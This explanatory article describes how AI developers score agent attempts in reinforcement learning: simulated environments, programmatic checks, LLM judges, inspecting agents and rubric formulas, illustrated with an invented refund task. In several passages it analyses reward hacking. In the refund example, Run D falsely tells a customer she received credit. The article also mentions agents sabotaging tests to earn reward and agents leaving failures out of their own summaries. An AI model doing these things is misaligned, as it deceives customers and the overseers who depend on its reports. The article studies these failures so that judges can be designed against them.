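# How judges turn agent trajectories into rewards in reinforcement learning

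## The training loop: agent, environment, judge and update

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. AI developers use it to train agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a web browser, a command line or a company's order database. During training, the agent attempts tasks in a simulated environment, which is software that stands in for the real website, computer or shop. A judge then scores each attempt. The judge can be a few lines of code or another language model. A training algorithm uses the scores from many attempts to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model writes, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The cycle then repeats with the changed model.

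The main alternative to reinforcement learning is imitation, in which a developer collects examples of good behaviour and trains the model to copy them. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces by clicking and typing, describes two limits of this approach. The quality of the examples constrains the result, and errors compound because one wrong click takes the agent to a screen that the examples never covered. With an error rate of $\epsilon$ per step, the worst-case loss over $H$ steps can grow with $\epsilon H^2$ instead of $\epsilon H$. Reinforcement learning can work without examples of good behaviour if it has a score, but the score has to reflect what the developer wants. If the judge gives a bad attempt a high score, training makes similar attempts more common.

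### A refund task and four attempts at it

In an invented example, an online shop's rules allow refunds for 30 days after a purchase and only a 40-dollar store credit after that. A customer misses the deadline and asks the shop's support agent for a refund anyway. The agent can look up orders, issue store credit, pay cash refunds and send messages.

A language model picks its words with some randomness, so the same model can handle the same request differently each time. Suppose it makes four attempts:

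| Run | Looks up the order? | What it does in the shop's system | What it tells the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Issues the 40-dollar credit | The deadline has passed, so she gets store credit |
| B | No | Issues the 40-dollar credit | The same as in Run A |
| C | Yes | Pays a cash refund | The deadline has passed, and what the rule is |
| D | Yes | Nothing | The deadline has passed, and the shop has issued her credit |

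Only Run A is right throughout. Run B reaches the right result by luck, because an agent that never checks the purchase date could also refuse cash to a customer who is still entitled to it. In Run C, the shop loses money it could have kept under its own rules. Run D is arguably the worst for the customer, who leaves expecting a credit that does not exist.

### State, observation, action, policy

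Researchers model this situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical framework for acting on incomplete information.

The *state* is everything in the environment that can affect what happens next. In the shop, it includes the order records, the credits issued so far and whatever the customer has not yet mentioned. The agent never sees the whole state, only an *observation*, such as the customer's latest message or the text of an order record it has looked up. The model responds with an *action*, which is either a message or a tool call (a structured request like "issue store credit, this order, 40 dollars"). The action may change the state, and the environment returns a new observation.

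Hu and colleagues write the history up to step $t$ as $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \ldots, o_t)$, which alternates observations $o$ and actions $a$. The *policy* is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action given the history. It is written $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's weights. An *agent* is the policy acting in an environment.

An *episode* is one attempt at a task, which ends when the agent finishes or runs out of steps. The *trajectory*, which many sources call a rollout, is the full record of the episode, including its observations, actions, tool results and final state. The *reward* is the number that the training algorithm receives for a trajectory or for one step of it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), who present *STEP*, a method for training agents on tasks with many turns, allow for a reward at every step but note that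 the intermediate ones may be unavailable. Often the only reward comes at the end. According to Hu and colleagues, an agent on a graphical interface may take 50 to 200 steps and then receive a 1 for success or a 0 for failure.

Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, a system for training agents that write code, state the aim of training for this case. In slightly simplified notation it is

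$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\ \tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(x, \tau) \,\right]$$

Here $x$ is a task from a pool $D$, $\tau$ is a trajectory that the policy produces on that task, and $r$ is the reward. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to maximize the average reward. The shop's rules appear in this expression only inside $r$. The agent may well read those rules in its instructions, but training reinforces following them only as far as the judge rewards it.

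### One turn of the loop, and where each part runs

NVIDIA publishes NeMo Gym, a library for building such environments, and NeMo RL, a companion library for training. Their documentation shows the loop as a set of separate programs that send each other requests over a network. NVIDIA's *Architecture* divides the environment side among four of these programs. The Environment Server receives each task and controls the order of events. The Agent Server runs the *harness*, the code that turns a language model into an agent by calling it repeatedly and passing on its tool calls. The Model Server forwards requests to the model. The Resources Server holds the shop's tools and database, as well as the judge.

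For the refund task, one turn of the loop runs as follows.

1. NeMo RL copies the policy's current weights to the inference engine, the program that generates the model's text.
2. The Environment Server takes the task from a dataset and has the Resources Server prepare a fresh state: here, a copy of the shop's database with the late order in it. Every attempt gets its own copy, so the credit from Run A does not turn up in Run B. As NVIDIA's *Environments* explains, a clean start is what allows a developer to attribute the reward to the agent's own actions.
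3. The harness sends the conversation to the model. If the model replies with a tool call, the Resources Server executes it, and the harness adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. In Run A the model asks for the order, receives the purchase date, issues the credit and writes to the customer. NVIDIA's *Configure Agents* gives this part as a short loop that stops when the model answers in plain text or reaches the step limit. A customer who writes back complicates matters, and NeMo Gym uses a different Environment Server for that case, one that routes the turns of the simulated customer and the agent.
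4. The Environment Server closes the agent's session. Only then does it ask the Resources Server to score the attempt, through a function with the name `verify()`. This is where the system calls the judge.
5. The Environment Server closes the task's session on the Resources Server, which discards the attempt's copy of the database.
6. NeMo RL receives the reward together with the exact tokens of the attempt (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and the probability that the policy gave to each token it wrote. From these it computes a change to the weights. Then it goes back to the first step, and the changed policy produces new trajectories.

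NVIDIA's *NeMo Gym Integration* describes how NeMo Gym connects to the training library. NeMo Gym runs on CPUs and holds no model. The policy runs on the GPUs used for training, and the environment reaches it only through web requests.

NVIDIA's layout is changing. In NVIDIA's *Environment Components*, an earlier page, the Agent Server runs the whole episode and requests the verdict at the end. Most agents in the library still work this way. The Agent Server is orchestration code, so the model is not grading itself. In the newer layout, the harness does not control when judging happens, so a developer can swap in another agent or benchmark without rewriting the order of calls.

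When the judge is itself a language model, `verify()` sends it an additional request. NVIDIA's *LLM-as-Judge* gives an example in which the policy answers harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Linux process, and the judge decides whether the policy helped or refused. The judge writes an analysis that ends with one of two fixed labels. Ordinary code then searches the judge's text for the labels and returns 1.0 for helping, 0.0 for refusing and 0.5 if it finds neither. The training algorithm uses only the number, not the analysis. The code also returns 0.5 if the request to the judge fails, so an attempt can receive half the maximum reward without being judged.

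When a sandbox crashes during an attempt, LEGO-RL keeps the trajectory in the batch but gives it zero weight, so that it has no effect on the update. Trajectories also contain text that the policy didn't write, such as tool results, and training should not push the model towards producing it. LEGO-RL therefore trains only on the policy's own tokens and uses the rest as context. It records those tokens as they are generated, because they are hard to identify afterwards if the harness has shortened or rewritten the conversation between calls. Du and colleagues report a correlation above 0.99 between the probabilities from the attempt and those that the trainer later recomputes.

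A real training run does all this for many attempts at once. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on agents that repair code, one update may need 512 environments running at the same time, for 64 tasks with eight attempts each, and a full run takes six to eight days. The eight attempts at each task are compared with one another. Runs A to D would form a small group of this kind.

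Collecting the attempts is slow, but sources disagree about which part takes the most time. Chen and colleagues timed 256 attempts at computer tasks, about 15 turns each, and found that the environment took up most of each turn and the model only a small fraction. *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), Hugging Face's review of 16 open-source training libraries, attributes the delay to the model. With a model of 32 billion parameters, generating one batch of attempts of 32,000 tokens each can take hours, while the training processors sit idle. Both accounts are plausible, because a desktop agent types a short command and waits for a window to open, whereas a reasoning model may write for pages before it does anything. The libraries in Hugging Face's review have converged on generating and training on separate groups of processors, so that neither group has to wait for the other. As a result, some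 trajectories come from a slightly older copy of the policy than the one being trained. LEGO-RL limits how old that copy may be, and its update formula corrects for the difference.

### Kinds of simulated environment

The refund task needs a database that changes and a customer who answers. Other tasks need a whole operating system. Developers build stand-ins for these in several ways and often combine methods.

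For code repair, the environment is a sandbox, an isolated computer (usually a software container) with a faulty program on it. In LEGO-RL, a current example, each attempt starts in a new sandbox with a code repository and a description of a bug. The agent reads files, edits them and runs commands, and then a set of tests determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. This training raised the share of problems that a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model solved in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs, from 64.0% to 70.4% when the model used the OpenHands harness. Isolation makes attempts repeatable and also limits the damage an agent can do. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training on about 280 such bugs, warns that an agent with an unrestricted command line will try dangerous commands. It recommends cutting off the network and filtering commands, partly so that the agent cannot earn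 the reward by sabotaging the tests.

Agents that use a mouse and keyboard train on copies of websites and desktops that run real software, such as WebArena's self-hosted websites and OSWorld's desktop systems. *CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce the computing resources needed to run hundreds of these copies. Parallel attempts must not share files, login sessions or database entries, because each attempt changes them, but they can share the application itself. For example, two attempts at a shopping task can use the same running web server if each stores its changes separately on top of a shared, read-only base. Yan and colleagues report up to 6.2 times as many attempts in the same time and about a ninth of the memory per environment. They also trained a small Qwen model in their system. Its success rate on OSWorld rose from 15.0% to 22.2% after it imitated a larger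 model's successful attempts, and to 26.0% after reinforcement learning. The same procedure in conventional containers ended at 25.5%. The difference is too small to mean much, but the similar results suggest that sharing the software did no harm.

The environments most similar to the refund task use a language model to play the user. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trains agents on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b plays the customer, the agent may send up to 45 messages, and a check of the shop's database determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. The paper uses retail tasks because the customer in them has no tools, so it cannot complete the task for the agent and earn the agent a reward. *SENTINEL* (2026) trains on the same retail domain with a larger Qwen model as the customer. Its training databases use the same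 shop rules and tools as the test but contain different users, orders and products, so the agent cannot benefit from memorizing particular orders.

In these retail environments, the customer is simulated but the database is real. Some developers also have a language model invent the tools' replies. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) uses one 8-billion-parameter model to simulate both the user and every tool. If the agent asks for the weather in Seattle, the simulator might invent a report of light rain. The paper argues that plausible, consistent replies are enough to teach the agent what it has to learn, which is to pick the right tool, supply the right city and date, and read the answer correctly.

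The defence is persuasive for weather reports, where asking changes nothing, but weaker for refunds. Yan and colleagues object that simulated replies leave out hidden state and real side effects, and the purpose of the refund task is a side effect, a credit to the customer. If the simulator makes up the reply "credit issued", the judge has no account to inspect. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) partly addresses this. Its simulating model keeps a structured record of the episode's state, which it must read before deciding what an action changes, and it is instructed to reproduce the errors that the real system would produce. Its accuracy still depends on what the developers managed to reconstruct from records of the real system. People use simulation anyway because, as *EnvACE* (2026) notes, environments that really execute each action are expensive to build and scale.

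### From game scores to LLM judges

For a long time, rewards were easy to define because researchers trained systems on games, which come with a score or a winner. Hu and colleagues take as their model case AlphaGo and AlphaZero, the game-playing programs of 2016 and 2017, which surpassed human experts with a reward only for the final win or loss.

Nobody can write down a score for a helpful answer in that way, so developers of language models turned to human preference. People compared pairs of answers, a second model learned to predict which one they would prefer, and its prediction became the reward. Later reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, learned largely from problems whose answers code can verify. Programmatic checks like these suit agents well because agents leave evidence, such as a changed web page, a passed test or a new database entry. Developers now also use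 LLM judges, language models that read the attempt and return a score, for qualities that code captures badly, such as whether the explanation to the customer was clear.

Older sources of reward remain in use alongside newer ones. NVIDIA lists exact matching, running tests, comparing states, LLM judges and trained reward models as current options, and recommends plain code wherever it suffices because it is faster, cheaper and more stable. The retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, show how much code can check in a case like the refund. According to *Counsel* (2026), the grading compares the final database with a known correct one and checks whether the agent gave the customer the required confirmations, such as a price. Hu and colleagues favour such checks because people can audit them, but do not assume that the checks are complete or impossible to game.

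## Kinds of judge and what each one sees

Unlike an LLM judge, the database check that grades the retail tasks is code, and it receives the shop's records rather than the conversation. It is easy to mistake the effects of receiving different information for the effects of using code.

A developer has to choose what the judge is and, separately, what evidence it gets. In Run D of the refund example, the agent announced a credit that it never issued. An LLM judge that receives only the conversation will probably pass this run, since the messages read much like those of Run A. A script that searches the agent's last message for "store credit" will pass it every time. If either judge can query the database, it finds no credit on the customer's account.

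### Five kinds of judge

A *programmatic check* is code. A *trained reward model* has learned from labelled examples to predict whether an attempt succeeded. An *LLM judge* in the usual sense reads a record of the attempt after it has ended. A newer kind of judge is itself an agent, which opens the application and looks for evidence. A developer can also use the policy's own model as the judge, either to read the record or to look for evidence in the application.

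Any of these judges can pass an attempt that failed (a *false positive*), or fail an attempt that succeeded (a *false negative*). A reward of 1 for Run D, for example, would be a false positive.

| Judge | Usual input | Cost | Tasks it can cover | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmatic check | Final state of a database, file or app; sometimes the tool log | Someone's time for each task, then almost nothing per attempt | Those whose success someone can express in code | Fails a correct solution that its writer did not foresee, or passes a fault that it does not test for |
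| Trained reward model | The task and part of the record, often the final screen | Labelled attempts to train on, then a model call per attempt | Those that resemble its training examples | Misjudges attempts unlike the ones it learned from |
| LLM judge that reads | Messages, tool log, screenshots, perhaps a reference solution | One or more model calls per attempt | Almost any that leaves a readable record | Accepts a plausible record, or misses a detail in a long one |
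| Judge that acts | The record, plus whatever it looks up | Many model calls and a live environment | Those whose result is still there to inspect | Looks in the wrong place and finds nothing |
| Policy's own model | Any of the above | No second model to train or host | Any that the model understands | Repeats the misunderstanding behind the attempt |

Programmatic checks take little compute to run but a lot of work to write. Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ProRe*, count more than 116 hand-written tests in the phone benchmark AndroidWorld and 150 in the desktop benchmark WindowsAgentArena. Writing that many is manageable for a benchmark, but training can require far more tasks. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, wanted to generate training data from 20,000 computer tasks, decided that checking the final state of each was infeasible, and used LLM judges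 instead.

Such code can also be wrong. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for judges, uses office tasks from OSWorld, whose scripts compare the agent's document with a correct one. The researchers also inspected every attempt by hand, because the scripts cannot cover every edge case and sometimes assign the wrong label.

Code can check the agent's steps as well as the final state. BFCL v3, a tool-use benchmark, passes a turn only if the final state matches the correct one and the agent's calls contain an expected path. A refund check built this way could require a call that looks up the order, in which case it would fail Run B. It would also fail an agent that learned the purchase date from a receipt the customer pasted into the chat.

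With a trained reward model, people label attempts instead of writing checks. Dai and colleagues object that the need for labelled data limits how far this approach can be extended. The judge also depends on which attempts people labelled. If every agent that announced a credit in the labelled refund attempts had really issued one, the reward model could learn to treat the announcement as a sign of success, and it would then pass Run D. WebRL, a system for training web agents, addresses part of this problem by training its reward model on attempts from the current policy. According to Hu and colleagues, this keeps the reward model matched to the policy's current behaviour.

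### Two LLM judges against human experts

LLM judges don't need code or labels for each task, but their quality varies considerably. Bu and colleagues compared two designs before choosing one. A Qwen model attempted 500 computer tasks randomly sampled from their collection, both judges scored the attempts, and experts checked the verdicts.

The first design comes from ZeroGUI, a system for training agents without human labels. It shows a model the screenshots of the attempt and asks several times whether the task succeeded. Hu and colleagues require a unanimous vote to reduce false positives. The second design, WebJudge, works in three stages. In Bu and colleagues' version, a model first lists the states that the task requires. It then describes what changed between consecutive screenshots. Finally, a model compares the list with the changes and gives a verdict.

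WebJudge agreed with the experts on 90.0% of attempts and ZeroGUI's vote on 76.6%. Bu and colleagues also report the F1 score, which leaves out correctly failed attempts and so cannot be inflated by an easy supply of obvious failures:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of correct passes, $FP$ the number of false positives and $FN$ the number of false negatives. WebJudge scored 77.27% and ZeroGUI 66.48%.

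The paper does not separate the two kinds of error, but its figures nearly determine them. WebJudge disagreed with the experts on 50 attempts, so its F1 score implies 85 correct passes. ZeroGUI disagreed on 117, which implies 116 correct passes. At least 116 attempts therefore succeeded, and WebJudge must have missed at least 31 of them. That leaves at most 19 false positives among its 50 errors. Since WebJudge missed 50 successes at the very most, no more than 135 attempts succeeded, and ZeroGUI missed no more than 19 of those. At least 98 of its 117 errors were false positives. (This assumes that both judges scored the same 500 attempts and that F1 counts success as the positive class.)

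By this measure, roughly half of the attempts that ZeroGUI's vote passed had actually failed, compared with less than a fifth for WebJudge. That is surprising, because the vote was designed to prevent false positives. A likely explanation is that the votes are not independent. If a model misjudges a set of screenshots once, it will probably do so again, and requiring a unanimous vote then adds little. Bu and colleagues credit WebJudge's advantage to its three stages, which is plausible, but they compared whole systems without removing one stage at a time. The experts were also reviewing verdicts that the judges had already given, which may have raised their agreement with both judges.

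### The same judge with different evidence

The refund runs show how much depends on the evidence, whatever the judge is. Run A looks right from every angle. The other three do not:

| Evidence | Run B, never checks the date | Run C, pays cash | Run D, does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Looks right | Looks right | Looks right |
| Tool log | No lookup | Cash payment | No credit issued |
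| Final database | Looks right | Cash payment | No credit issued |

The tool log works best here, but only because the shop's tools have clear names. When an agent works by clicking, its log is a list of clicks, and the judge needs information about what each one does. Dai and colleagues describe an agent that had to turn on Bluetooth and did so by pressing "Pair new device", which switches Bluetooth on as a side effect. The judge lacked this information and marked a correct attempt as a failure. The database doesn't record what the customer was told, so an agent that issued the credit and then told her she would get nothing would pass a query on the final state.

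*SmartSnap* (2025), which presents a method from Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team for training phone agents, explains why two easily collected kinds of evidence are inadequate. The agent's own summary is untrustworthy because leaving out failures can earn the agent a higher reward. A final screenshot is genuine but may show the wrong thing. For example, an agent can fill in a table correctly and then return to the home page, so the last image doesn't show the table. Some tasks also require a before-and-after comparison, which one image cannot provide.

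Dai and colleagues tested four earlier judges for phone agents, giving each one either the last screen or the full record. With the full record, average accuracy rose for all four by 0.8 to 6.1 percentage points, reaching 84.6% to 88.4%. Each judge's design stayed the same, so the gain came from the extra evidence.

More evidence does not always help, though. *SmartSnap* argues that long records full of irrelevant steps make a model more likely to hallucinate and to pass failed attempts. Shi and colleagues tested judges that could inspect office documents, giving them screenshots, a structured text description of the screen, or both. The combination worked best for spreadsheets, but screenshots alone did better for Word documents. The researchers suggest that the extra input sometimes distracts the judge.

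#### A reference solution

A judge can also receive an example of a correct solution. *AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent on tasks that a model invents, and the process that creates the tasks also produces such examples. A model first explores the environment without a task. A second prompt then turns the record of that exploration into a task that the exploration happens to solve, and extracts the solution. The system runs the solution and discards the task if the solution fails.

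During training, the judge checks whether the agent's record contains every essential step in this reference, either in the same form or as a functional equivalent. It gives a zero to attempts with invented, irrelevant or needlessly repeated steps. Other attempts get a graded score, high if correct and low if not.

Zhai and colleagues trained an agent on the same tasks with each of three versions of the judge. The agent barely improved when the judge's prompt only asked for a score. Adding the scoring rules produced a clear gain, and adding the reference solution produced a further substantial one. Most comparisons of judges do not provide such direct evidence that the instructions and information given to a judge affect what a policy learns. The benchmarks' own programmatic checks measured the result, so higher scores from the judge could not by themselves make the agent look better.

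The paper concludes that training on invented tasks comes close to training on the benchmarks' original ones. The results support this more strongly on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, than on BFCL v3. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters completed 18.0% of AppWorld tasks before training, 44.3% after training on invented tasks, and 46.1% after training on the original ones. On BFCL v3, the corresponding figures were 41.6%, 60.3%, and 68.6%. The runs on invented tasks also introduced the LLM judge, so either the tasks or the judge could account for the remaining gap.

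For the refund, a reference would list the lookup, the credit and the message. A judge can compare it with the tool log to find that the lookup is missing in Run B and the credit is missing in Run D. If the judge has only the conversation, the reference doesn't help it catch the missing credit, because the agent wrote that the customer got the 40 dollars listed in the reference.

#### Evidence that the agent selects

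*SmartSnap* keeps the evidence short by making the agent choose it. When the agent finishes, it submits a message and a list of step numbers. Software then copies those steps from the record for the judge, each with the action and the environment's direct response, so the agent cannot alter their content.

The agent may also take extra steps to produce better evidence. For example, after it installs a browser extension, the confirmation window closes. That proves little, so the agent can open the toolbar and capture the new icon. The judge is an LLM with strict instructions to treat anything the evidence does not show as not having happened. Run D fails under this rule because no step in its record shows a credit.

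The same rule can also make a judge miss violations. An agent that issues the credit and then also pays the cash refund can submit the step with the credit and omit the payment. A judge that treats missing events as events that never happened will pass it. The steps an agent selects can prove that it did something, but they are weak evidence that it did nothing else. Tasks that forbid certain actions, including most tasks with a company policy attached, therefore need a judge that can see more than the steps the agent submits.

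*SmartSnap* reports gains of up to 26.08% for a model of 8 billion parameters and 16.66% for one of 30 billion on AndroidLab, a benchmark of 138 phone tasks. The baseline is the same models prompted without training. The results show that training with selected evidence works, but not how much of the gain a judge with the full record would have achieved.

Some developers also give the judge the model's private reasoning, but training on the judge's score can then change that reasoning.

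### Judges that act in the environment

If the record may omit what matters, the judge can inspect the environment itself. In ProRe, a system that Dai and colleagues propose, a general language model plans the inspection, an agent that knows how to operate phone apps carries it out, and the language model then gives the verdict.

When an agent's task is to photograph something twice, the screenshots show the camera app but may not show whether the app saved any pictures. ProRe handles this case as follows.

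1. The planning model works out what success would look like and writes a short inspection task, such as finding the newly taken photos.
2. After the policy has finished, the inspecting agent opens the gallery on the same phone and looks.
3. The inspecting agent's model writes two lists of claims, one about what the policy did and one about what the inspection found.
4. The planning model removes irrelevant claims, checks whether the rest confirm or contradict each other, and returns success or failure.

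In the shop, the inspection task would be to open the customer's account and list recent credits. Run D would fail at the fourth step, where the agent claims a credit but the account shows none.

Inspection is useful only if it is easier than the task itself. It usually is, because the inspecting agent has to reach the right page but not change anything on it. On three phone benchmarks, the agent Dai and colleagues used completed 64% to 67% of inspection tasks, compared with 27.5% to 53.6% of the original tasks. It still failed about a third of the inspections, and an inspection that ends on the wrong page can look exactly like a task the policy never did.

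The breakdown of errors shows this. A judge that only read the record wrongly passed 7.7% of attempts and wrongly failed 3.4%. With a simple form of inspection, false positives fell to 2.6% but false negatives rose to 7.9%, so total accuracy hardly changed. With better planning of the inspections, comparison of claims and repeated inspection, both rates were 2.6%. The percentages suggest a sample of little more than a hundred attempts, so each of these changes involves only a few cases. The direction still makes sense, because a judge that looks for proof catches false claims of success but misses real successes if it looks badly.

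Across more than 3,000 attempts, ProRe reached 93.7% accuracy and an F1 score of 83.0%, compared with 88.4% and 63.6% for the best of the four earlier judges. An inspection cost about six cents per attempt, while the judges that only read cost one to two cents. Unlike those judges, the inspecting agent can change what it inspects, for instance by tapping "Save" to find out what the button does. ProRe instructs the planning model to ignore any result that the inspecting agent caused, but this protects the verdict only when the model identifies those results.

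#### AJ-Bench

ProRe differs in several ways from the judges it competed with, whereas AJ-Bench, a benchmark by Shi and colleagues, isolates the ability to investigate by testing the same model with and without tools. It contains 155 tasks and 516 labelled attempts from web search, work with files and databases, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, the researchers replayed each attempt's actions to restore the environment to its final state, so that the judge could list files, query tables or open the document.

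GPT-5 mini scored an average F1 of 59.0% when it only read the record and 72.4% with tools. DeepSeek V3.2 went from 64.5% to 77.3%. The gains varied by task. GPT-5 mini gained 31 points on presentations but less than 2 on Postgres databases. The paper does not explain the difference, but a record of database work already contains queries and their results in plain text, whereas a record of clicks on a slide shows little about how the slide turned out.

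Shi and colleagues say that even a weaker model with tools can match the best models without them. That holds for DeepSeek V3.2 but not quite for GPT-5 mini, which scored 72.4% with tools, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1% from reading alone. More reasoning was a poor substitute for tool access. GPT-5 mini did slightly better at medium reasoning effort than at low, then worse again at high. Allowing more rounds of tool use helped on every group of tasks they tried, especially when few rounds were allowed.

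The models date from 2025, and newer ones probably score higher at both reading and investigating. The labels for the broad web searches call for caution because the correct answers came from a vote among six language models, two of which (GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) are also among the judges tested. But these searches account for only 27 of the 516 attempts, and people checked the labels for the office tasks, where the gains were large.

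### The policy's own model as judge

Using one model as both policy and judge is cheap, and it can plausibly work because checking is often easier than doing. A model may recognise a failure that it could not have avoided. Dai and colleagues suggest building the policy and the inspecting agent from the same model. As training improved the model, it would inspect more accurately, and the more accurate rewards would improve it further. They present this as an opportunity and did not train a model that way.

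ProRe's experiments include a partial test, because V-Droid, a phone agent, served both as one of the policies and as the inspecting agent. ProRe's verdicts were 93.1% accurate on V-Droid's own attempts, compared with 91.4% and 96.5% on those of two other agents. V-Droid could evidently gather evidence against itself. But Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the inspections and gave the verdict, so the result doesn't show whether V-Droid could have judged that evidence fairly.

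A judge that runs on the same model as the policy can miss errors that come from a misreading they share. Suppose the refund agent misreads the shop's rules, believes that customers have 60 days, and pays cash to a customer on day 45. A second copy of the model queries the database, finds the cash payment and passes the attempt, because it has misread the rules in the same way. Complete evidence doesn't help when the judge is wrong about what counts as success. The shared model isn't a problem in Run D, where both copies agree that the customer should get a credit, and the copy that opens the account can see that she has none. If the judge uses the policy's current weights, every update also changes the judge, so a rising score may mean better attempts or a more lenient judge. Using a frozen copy as the judge removes that ambiguity but doesn't correct the shared misreading.

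### Why the two kinds of error do different damage

Suppose that a judge returns 1 or 0, passes a fraction $\alpha$ of failed attempts and fails a fraction $\beta$ of successful ones. A success then earns $1-\beta$ on average and a failure earns $\alpha$. The difference between them is

$$(1-\beta) - \alpha = 1 - \alpha - \beta$$

If the errors occur at random, the two kinds have the same effect in this expression. Each reduces the advantage of succeeding, and training still favours success on average as long as $\alpha + \beta$ is below 1. In practice, the two kinds do different damage, for reasons that can't be seen in the average.

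The share of rewarded attempts that actually succeeded depends partly on how often the policy succeeds. If 10 of 100 attempts at a hard task succeed, a judge that wrongly fails 10% of successes and wrongly passes 10% of failures will pass 9 successes and 9 failures, so half of the rewarded attempts will have failed. This problem is hard to see from the judge's accuracy alone. One of the agents that Dai and colleagues tested succeeded on only 7.9% of its tasks, so a judge that marked every attempt as a failure would have been about 92% accurate. The best earlier judges were 93% to 94% accurate on this agent, but their F1 scores were only 20% to 22%.

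Training also compares attempts at the same task in small groups. If all eight attempts in a group fail and the judge scores them all 0, the group provides no training signal. But if the judge has a false-positive rate of 10%, there is a 57% chance that it rewards at least one of the eight, and training then reinforces a failed attempt. A false negative on a hard task is less harmful. It may hide the only success in a group, in which case the group again provides no signal. On an easy task, false negatives are more harmful than false positives. When seven or eight attempts in a group succeed, a false negative leads training to discourage a successful attempt, while there are few failures for the judge to pass by mistake.

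The larger difference comes from systematic errors. A judge that reads only the conversation passes Run D every time, and announcing a credit takes less work than issuing one. Each update therefore makes the policy more likely to exploit the mistake by announcing credits it hasn't issued, and the judge makes the error more often as training goes on. Meanwhile, the average reward rises, so training appears to be going well.

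Systematic false negatives, by contrast, become rarer during training, because the policy gradually stops using a valid method that the check rejects. The policy loses a good method, or learns nothing if no other method passes. That can be a serious problem, but it tends to show up as a low score, which gives a developer a reason to read the failed attempts and find the fault.

Neither Dai and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues trained a policy with the judges they measured, so this account is based on how the update works, not on an experiment that varied one error at a time. It explains why several designs tend to be strict. ZeroGUI requires unanimity, and *SmartSnap* requires unmistakable proof. Under *SmartSnap*, an agent that fails for lack of proof can learn to collect more. An agent judged by a fixed script can't do this. If it succeeds only once in fifty attempts and a strict script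 rejects that success, it has nothing to learn from.

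## How a graded trajectory becomes one number

A judge can report several facts about one attempt. In Run C of the refund example, the agent looked up the order and explained the rule, but then paid cash. The training algorithm needs a single number, so the developer must decide how much each fact counts. That decision affects which attempts training reinforces, even when the judge makes no mistakes.

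### Pass or fail, graded scales and rubrics

The simplest score is pass or fail. If a pass means that the agent issued the credit and paid no cash, Runs A and B earn 1 and Runs C and D earn 0. This ignores the missing lookup in Run B. A graded scale, say from 0 to 10, can reflect such differences, but the judge has to decide how many points to deduct for a missing lookup, and it may decide differently on the next attempt. With a weighted rubric, the developer settles this in advance by listing criteria and their weights. The judge only decides which criteria are met, and code calculates the score.

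Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for this. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something the developer wants and negative for something the developer wants to prevent. The judge sets $g_k$ to 1 if the criterion holds for the attempt and to 0 otherwise. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

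The numerator is the sum of the weights of the desired criteria that the attempt meets and the absolute weights of the undesired criteria that it avoids. The table shows how many points each refund run earns under one possible rubric, and how many an agent that does nothing earns.

| Criterion | Weight | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues the store credit | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
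| Checks the order first | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gives the customer the reason | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pays cash | −4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| **Reward (points divided by 10)** | | **1.0** | **0.8** | **0.3** | **0.7** | **0.4** |

If the judge believes the agent's false claim about the credit, Run D earns 1.0, the same as Run A. But even 0.7 seems generous for an agent that misled a customer. An agent that issued the credit without checking the order or explaining anything would also earn 0.7.

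The rubric has no criterion for false statements. The developer could add one with a weight of −5, which would lower Run D's score to 7/15, or about 0.47. However, any attempt that makes no false statements would gain points. Run C's score would rise from 0.3 to 0.53, and the score for doing nothing would rise from 0.4 to 0.6.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula in which doing nothing earns 0. The formula subtracts the weights of an attempt's faults and divides by the positive weights only. With the original four criteria, Runs A to D earn 1.0, 0.67, −0.17 and 0.5.

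For any one task, the two formulas differ only by a shift and a change of scale. Here, the first reward is 0.6 times the second plus 0.4, so a training algorithm that compares attempts at the same task and rescales the differences will treat the two alike. The 0.4 for doing nothing is misleading mainly when someone reads the average reward as a measure of quality. Under both formulas, doing nothing beats paying cash, so a policy that tries only those two options will learn to do nothing.

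The penalty part of the formula remains untested in Mahmoud and colleagues' own experiments, because all the weights in their datasets were positive.

### Comparing attempts with one another

A judge can compare two attempts and pick the better one instead of scoring each separately. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends this when relative quality matters more than an absolute score. To get a reward for each attempt, a developer can have the judge compare every pair and use each attempt's share of wins. *IRPM* (2026) notes that the computation this takes grows with the square of the number of attempts. Four attempts make six pairs, and eight make 28.

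A judge can also rank the whole group at once. *EvoRS* (2026) calls this listwise scoring and describes it as suitable for ranking several responses to the same request. OpenPipe's *RULER* is a widely available version for agents.

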